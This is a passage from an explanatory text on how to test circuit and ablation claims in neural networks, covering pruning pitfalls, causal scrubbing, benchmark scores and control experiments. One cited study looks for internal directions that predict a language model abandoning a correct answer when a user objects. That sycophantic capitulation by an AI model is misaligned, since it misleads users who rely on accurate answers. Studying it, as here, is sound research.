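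Drori also tested whether pruned circuits generalise like the model. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the pronoun that follows should match the gender of the first name. The pruning prompts always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. The original model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it cannot have been relying on this opposite-gender rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and it often returned a circuit that followed the opposite-gender rule and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

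Normalisation makes such results easier to obtain because it enlarges whatever remains after pruning, so a few nodes that push weakly towards the answer can determine it. When Drori held normalisation at its original scale, the circuits had to be much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scale does not solve the problem by itself.

### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

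In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who had seen similar failures suggested a harder test. The experimenter chooses which components to keep. An adversary, in practice an optimisation algorithm, then chooses which of the others to ablate and which to leave running, so as to make the loss as high as possible:

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \max_{R \,\subseteq\, M \setminus C} L(M \setminus R)$$

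The ordinary test covers only the case where $R$ is everything outside the circuit. In the example with four components, the adversary would leave the −2 and −3 running, and the logit would fall from +5 to 0. If the components outside the circuit had no effect on the task, the choice of $R$ would make no difference. The commenter adds that this removes the need to hold normalisation fixed.

The test can be too harsh. If two components outside a circuit contribute +2 and −2 on every prompt, they cancel out in the model, but an adversary can ablate the first and keep the second. An adversary that chose a new set of components to ablate for each input could also break a good circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter makes it choose one set for a whole batch of inputs. The comment gives no results for Drori's circuits, so it is still unclear whether the test would have rejected them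 while accepting better ones.

### Causal scrubbing

All of these tests show only which parts of a model matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests whether a researcher is right about what those parts do. The researcher writes a simple program meant to describe the model and specifies which component corresponds to each step. The method then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the description is correct.

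Suppose each input has three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, component D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds, and component C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter can then make these replacements:

| Component | Allowed replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its activation on (8, 0, 4) | The first number exceeds 3 in both |
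| D | Its activation on (1, 6, 2) | At least one check succeeds in both |
| C | Its activation on any input | The hypothesis gives it no role |

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes random replacements of this kind at every step. If performance drops, at least one replacement that should have been harmless caused harm, so the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Ordinary resampling of everything outside a circuit uses only the kind of replacement in the last row.

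Redwood Research acknowledges that a hypothesis can pass and still be wrong. The test checks whether a component treats certain inputs alike, not how it represents them. A full version also takes a lot of compute because it follows every path through the model separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### How a benchmark scores circuits

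A single faithfulness score depends on how large the researcher allowed the circuit to be. *MIB*, the 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore asks each search method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. With $m$ as the logit difference and $\emptyset$ as the model with everything ablated, it defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

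so that 0 means no better than the fully ablated model and 1 means equal to the intact one. It then computes two scores over all sizes $k$:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the model, including doing better than it. If $f$ is 0.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, as it would be for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5 rather than 0.

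*MIB* tests all circuits with counterfactual ablation. It also includes a model that researchers trained to use a known circuit for the IOI task, so they can directly compare the circuit a method finds with the known one. The table compares several searches, three of which use EAP.

| Search method | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC for finding the known circuit (higher is better) |
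|---|---|---|
| EAP with counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.44 |

In GPT-2 small, searching with counterfactual ablation gave much better scores than searching with averages or fitted constants. *MIB* attributes this partly to the match between the search and the test, as Miller and colleagues would predict. The advantage disappeared on the model with the known circuit.

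Patching each connection in turn had the best CMD in GPT-2 small but did worse than chance at finding the known circuit in a different model. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and this method used fewer examples because it is slow. But it fits Drori's warning that a search can do well on circuit size and task performance without finding the mechanism the model uses.

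## Controls for telling a specific effect from general damage

An ablation that lowers a model's score shows that the model does worse after that change. It does not yet show that the component did anything for the task in particular, because a large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a network lowers the score. To claim more, an experimenter needs to know how much harm a comparable but irrelevant intervention does. Different comparisons address different rival explanations:

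| Comparison | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Random components | Ablating any component does this much harm |
| Other components from the same layer | Everything in this part of the network is sensitive |
| A disturbance of equal size at the same place | Any change this large would do the same harm |
| An unrelated task | The ablation harms everything the model does |
| Inputs not used for selection | The component came out on top by luck |

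Random components are the easiest comparison, but they can mislead if the suspected components are in a layer that everything depends on, because any head in that layer will look important compared with a head from another layer. Other heads from the same layer are a fairer comparison, although some may write much less to the residual stream than the suspected head does.

Retesting a head on new inputs helps show whether its measured effect was due to chance. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for a task, and sampling error gives each measured effect a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest measured effect will still be about 0.13, but the same head's effect on new inputs will average zero.

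An experimenter can also compare the best head's score with the best score that chance produces across all heads. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for heads whose output predicts whether a language model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The study shuffled the outcome labels 200 times and recorded the highest score among all heads each time. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of 336 heads had an AUROC of 0.677. This was not distinguishable from chance at the 5% level, because the best head scored about 0.678 or higher in 5% of the shuffles.

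A control direction should come from the same model as the direction being tested. Aamir and Bin Adil removed a direction from Qwen2.5-7B that predicted when the model would reverse a correct answer, and the share of correct answers it reversed fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. As a control, they removed a direction that had failed their validation test from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The share fell by 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1. This is weak evidence that the first effect was specific, because the control used a different model and its interval includes the 4.8-point fall seen in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would have been a closer comparison.

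### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang combined most of these controls in one experiment. Each of 200 prompts listed four common words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang used half of the prompts to select heads and the other half to test them, zeroing one head at a time and recording the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. The falls are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a fall of 0.41 nats cuts a probability by about a third.

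Huang first ran a faulty program that zeroed a mixture of heads. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct method, and the top five heads were all different, so no later control could have made these results valid.

With the correct method, Huang selected three heads in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the test prompts, their effects compared with those of 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as follows:

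| Heads | Average fall when one head is zeroed (nats) | Middle 90% of the control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set of either kind reached 0.412, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. The heads also ranked almost the same in importance in the two halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Lucky selection and the general sensitivity of those layers are therefore poor explanations. The heads were zeroed one at a time, so these numbers do not measure the effect of removing all five together.

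The evidence that the heads serve copying in particular was much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on simple additions from its effect on copying. The average difference for the selected heads was 0.139 nats, so zeroing one of them also worsened arithmetic performance by about 0.273 nats. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting regardless of the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads passed this test, with a difference of 0.492 and p = 0.001.

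Arithmetic is a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small got none of the additions right. Zeroing a head cannot damage an ability the model lacks, and the change in log-probability may reflect only how the model spreads its guesses. A task the model does about as well as copying would have been more informative. Huang concludes that the heads have a repeatable effect larger than that of the matched controls, but does not claim that they compute the copying.

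### Disturbances of equal size

Heads differ in the length of the vectors they write to the residual stream, so matching heads by layer does not match the size of the change. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, added a control matched for size in a study of image classifiers. MambaVision's blocks use either attention or Mamba, which scans the patches of an image in order and keeps a running summary.

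Replacing a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$ amounts to adding $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the stream. In the control run, Kousar and Zia left the output in place and added the same numbers in a shuffled order:

$$\text{ablation: } x + \Delta = \bar x, \qquad \text{control: } x + \Pi\Delta, \quad \text{with } \|\Pi\Delta\| = \|\Delta\|$$

Here $\Pi$ is a fixed shuffle of the vector's entries. If $\Delta$ is (3, −1, 0), the shuffled version might be (0, 3, −1). The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it no longer cancels what the block computed. The content effect is the accuracy of the control run minus the accuracy after the real ablation, so a positive value means that removing the block's own output did more harm than adding the shuffled vector.

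In MambaVision-T, the smallest version, replacing a single block lowered accuracy on 50,000 photographs by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy by almost the same amount and put the 12 blocks in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. For the block that seemed most important, accuracy fell by 1.13 points when the block was replaced and by 1.29 when its disturbance was shuffled. The researchers also ran the control on DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers built only on attention, to check that it could detect content at all.

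| Model | Average damage from one block (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

The content share compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical damage. It is 0 if the shuffled disturbances reproduce every block's damage, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

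Kousar and Zia conclude that ablating one MambaVision block mostly measures how fragile the network is at that point. Disturbances of about the same size relative to the stream caused a loss of 0.58 points in one attention block and 0.08 in one Mamba block. The attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks within a stage, so this difference could reflect position rather than block type. MambaVision-T's content share is not unusual. Ablating any one of its blocks does so little damage that the content effect could hardly be large, but relative to that damage the effect is about as large as in Swin-T.

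The control run and the ablation could do equal damage for different reasons, because the control keeps the block's information and adds clutter, while the ablation removes the information. The agreement across 12 blocks makes coincidence less likely, but a block's content might still matter, with the rest of the network making up for its loss. Ablating all six attention blocks together supports this possibility. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled disturbances that kept the same alignment between blocks. About 12.8 points therefore depended on what the blocks computed, although single ablations had shown almost none of this effect.

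The shuffled control can also be too harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can move a large value into an entry that is normally small, producing an input unlike any the next layers may have received before. Kousar and Zia also ran a control that flips the signs of randomly chosen entries but keeps their sizes. This is gentler, but it leaves about half of the entries exactly as they are in the real ablation. A single shuffle can also give a misleading result. For one Swin-T block, the content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 when averaged over ten.

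### Measures that run out of room

A control is useless if the measure cannot detect damage. GPT-2 small scored 0% on Huang's additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, so its accuracy could fall, but accuracy could miss smaller losses. For example, if the right word's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other word overtakes it, accuracy stays the same while the log-probability falls by 0.59 nats.

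Log-probability also has a weakness, because it changes when a model becomes more or less confident overall. Suppose three answers have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the second is right. Doubling all the logits leaves the order unchanged but lowers the right answer's log-probability from −2.1 to −4.0. If the first answer were right, its log-probability would rise instead. An ablation can cause this kind of rescaling through normalisation alone.

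Kousar and Zia ran into this problem in MambaVision. Ablating one of the last attention blocks lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the right class. They added the rank of the right class as a third measure because rescaling the logits does not change it. The real and shuffled disturbances worsened this rank by nearly the same amount, so Kousar and Zia interpreted the differences in log-probability as changes in confidence.

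Measuring the probability of the right answer is particularly likely to miss components that oppose that answer. Zhang and Nanda missed negative name mover 11.10 in the IOI task because the corrupted run had already reduced the probability of "Mary" to about 0.03. Restoring the head lowered it by a further 0.022, but their threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027.

Replacing all the names with unrelated ones made the problem worse, because it left "Mary" with a probability of 0.0005. Neither negative name mover then showed up in probability, but both still showed up in logit difference. Ablation in a clean run has the opposite limit, because if the right answer already has a probability of 0.99, ablating a head that opposes it can raise that probability by at most 0.01.

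Another reason to prefer logit difference, given by Zhang and Nanda, is that it cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head contributes nothing to the choice between Mary and John, but it would look important if we measured only the logit of "Mary".

### When ablating the suspected heads does nothing

A null result also needs controls. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Researchers had hoped to use its attention weights to identify which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, then zeroed the highest-ranked heads and measured how well attention scores predicted which genes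 change activity when biologists suppress one gene.

| What was ablated | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 |
| 5 or 10 top-ranked heads | 0.704 |
| 20 top-ranked heads | 0.703 |
| 50 top-ranked heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| MLP block in layer 15, or in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| MLP block in layer 8 | 0.699 |

Intervening on the top-ranked heads produced no statistically significant changes, while intervening on random heads or the MLP block in layer 8 did small but significant harm, so the measure could detect damage. Kendiukhov also checked that the interventions had taken effect and found that zeroing the top-ranked heads changed the model's output logits 23 times as much as zeroing random ones. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads are redundant and that no small group of them holds the regulatory signal.

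A simpler possible explanation is that the ablation experiments took their scores from attention in layer 13, for which Kendiukhov reports the same score as the baseline, 0.704. If so, ablating a later layer, or the MLP block in layer 13, which runs after the attention, could not have changed the scores. This would explain why those ablations gave exactly the baseline. The top-ranked heads may also have been mostly in late layers, where attention matched the database best, whereas about 14 of 20 random heads would come before layer 13.

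Intervening on random heads from the same layers would have distinguished between these explanations. The logit check does not distinguish between them, because a late head can strongly change the output without affecting attention in an earlier layer. A check that an intervention worked has to follow the path from the component to the quantity being measured.

### The size and direction of a disturbance

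A damaged model can fail in many ways, so a shift towards one predicted answer is better evidence of a specific effect than a loss of performance is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which studies how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its own answers with phrases such as "Almost certain". They suspected that the model forms the rating at the line break just after its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating.

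In one experiment, replacing the embeddings of the answer with averages made the model report the lowest confidence. Restoring the residual stream at the line break in layer 25 then recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token instead recovered −1.4%. Before restoration, the activations at both positions had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their clean values (1 means that two vectors point the same way), so the two interventions seemed similar in size. The match is only approximate, because activations whose similarities both round to 0.999 can differ by a factor of 1.7 in their perpendicular distance from the clean vector.

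Kumaran and colleagues also copied the activation at the line break from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the model's stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. As a control, they swapped activations between questions with the same level of confidence. These swaps also inserted material from the wrong question but did not produce the same shifts, so general disruption from foreign content cannot explain the result.

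They also argue that their interventions kept activations within the normal range, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they added a confidence vector at the stronger of the two settings they checked, the similarity to the original activation was 0.992 to 0.995. In normal runs, 95% of pairs of activations at those positions had a similarity of at least 0.997 or 0.998, so this setting fell outside the usual range.

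Even a similarity of 0.998 would prove little. Activations from quite different questions are that similar, probably because they share a large constant part, so the activation for a wrong question would pass the test. The experiments with planted pathways also showed that a misleading intervention can be closer to normal activations than a genuine one. The swaps and the neighbouring token support the conclusion much better than the distances do.

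### A protocol for one attention head

Suppose a researcher suspects that head 8.3 of a language model helps it continue repeated word lists by carrying the next word forward. The researcher could go from this hypothesis to a claim in the following steps.

1. Write down the prediction, the main measure, the replacement value and the comparisons before running the test.
2. Confirm that the code changes only this head's output and that removing the intervention restores the original run. Use the same software and numerical precision throughout. Aamir and Bin Adil found that lower precision alone changed about one label in ten.
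3. Check that the intact model's scores leave room for change in both directions, and record logit difference, log-probability and accuracy.
4. Select the head on one set of prompts and test it on another.
5. Replace its output with an average over ordinary text, then repeat the test with zero and with samples from other prompts.
6. Run the same replacement on the other heads in layer 8, and on an unrelated task that the model does equally well.
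7. Add a shuffled disturbance of equal size, averaged over at least ten shuffles. Shuffle what the head adds to the residual stream, since the output projection could change the length of a vector shuffled earlier.
8. Copy in the head's output from a list with a different next word, and check whether the model now leans towards that word. As a control, copy from a different list with the same next word.
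9. Repeat the main ablation with later components held at their normal outputs, to see whether they compensate.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Test on new prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Average in place of the head's output | Log-probability falls by 0.35 nats |
| Zero in place of the head's output | Falls by 0.50 |
| Average in place of another head in layer 8 | Falls by 0.04 on average, 0.12 at most |
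| Shuffled disturbance of equal size | Falls by 0.08 |
| Average in place of the head's output, unrelated task | Falls by 0.05 |
| Output copied from a list with a different next word | Logit difference moves 1.2 towards that word |
| Output copied from a list with the same next word | Logit difference moves by 0.1 |

The researcher could then write: "On repeated word lists, replacing head 8.3's output with its average lowers the log-probability of the right word by 0.35 nats. This drop is larger than when we do the same to any other head in its layer or apply a shuffled disturbance of equal size, and larger than the drop on the unrelated task we tested. The head's output carries information about which word comes next." The results would not support saying that the head does the copying by itself, that the model cannot copy without it, or that it has no other function.

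If the methods disagree, the report should give every result with its interval and say which test the researcher had planned as the main one. The methods measure different things, so averaging their results would hide the disagreement. For example, if replacing a head's output with zero lowered the log-probability by 0.50 nats but replacing it with its average had no effect, the report should claim only that the model needs some output from this head, and should not mention the next word. If log-probability falls but accuracy and rank stay the same, the claim should be about the model's confidence.

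Ablation and restoration can also give different results, as Kumaran and colleagues found when they repeated their study on Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering. Restoring the activation at the line break after the answer brought back much of the confidence lost in the damaged run, but replacing that activation with an average in a normal run had no more effect than doing so at the next token. They suggest that the reasoning text holds the same information, so the model can do without the line break. The activation at the line break is therefore sufficient to restore much of the lost confidence in the damaged run, but the ablation gave no evidence that it is necessary in a normal one.
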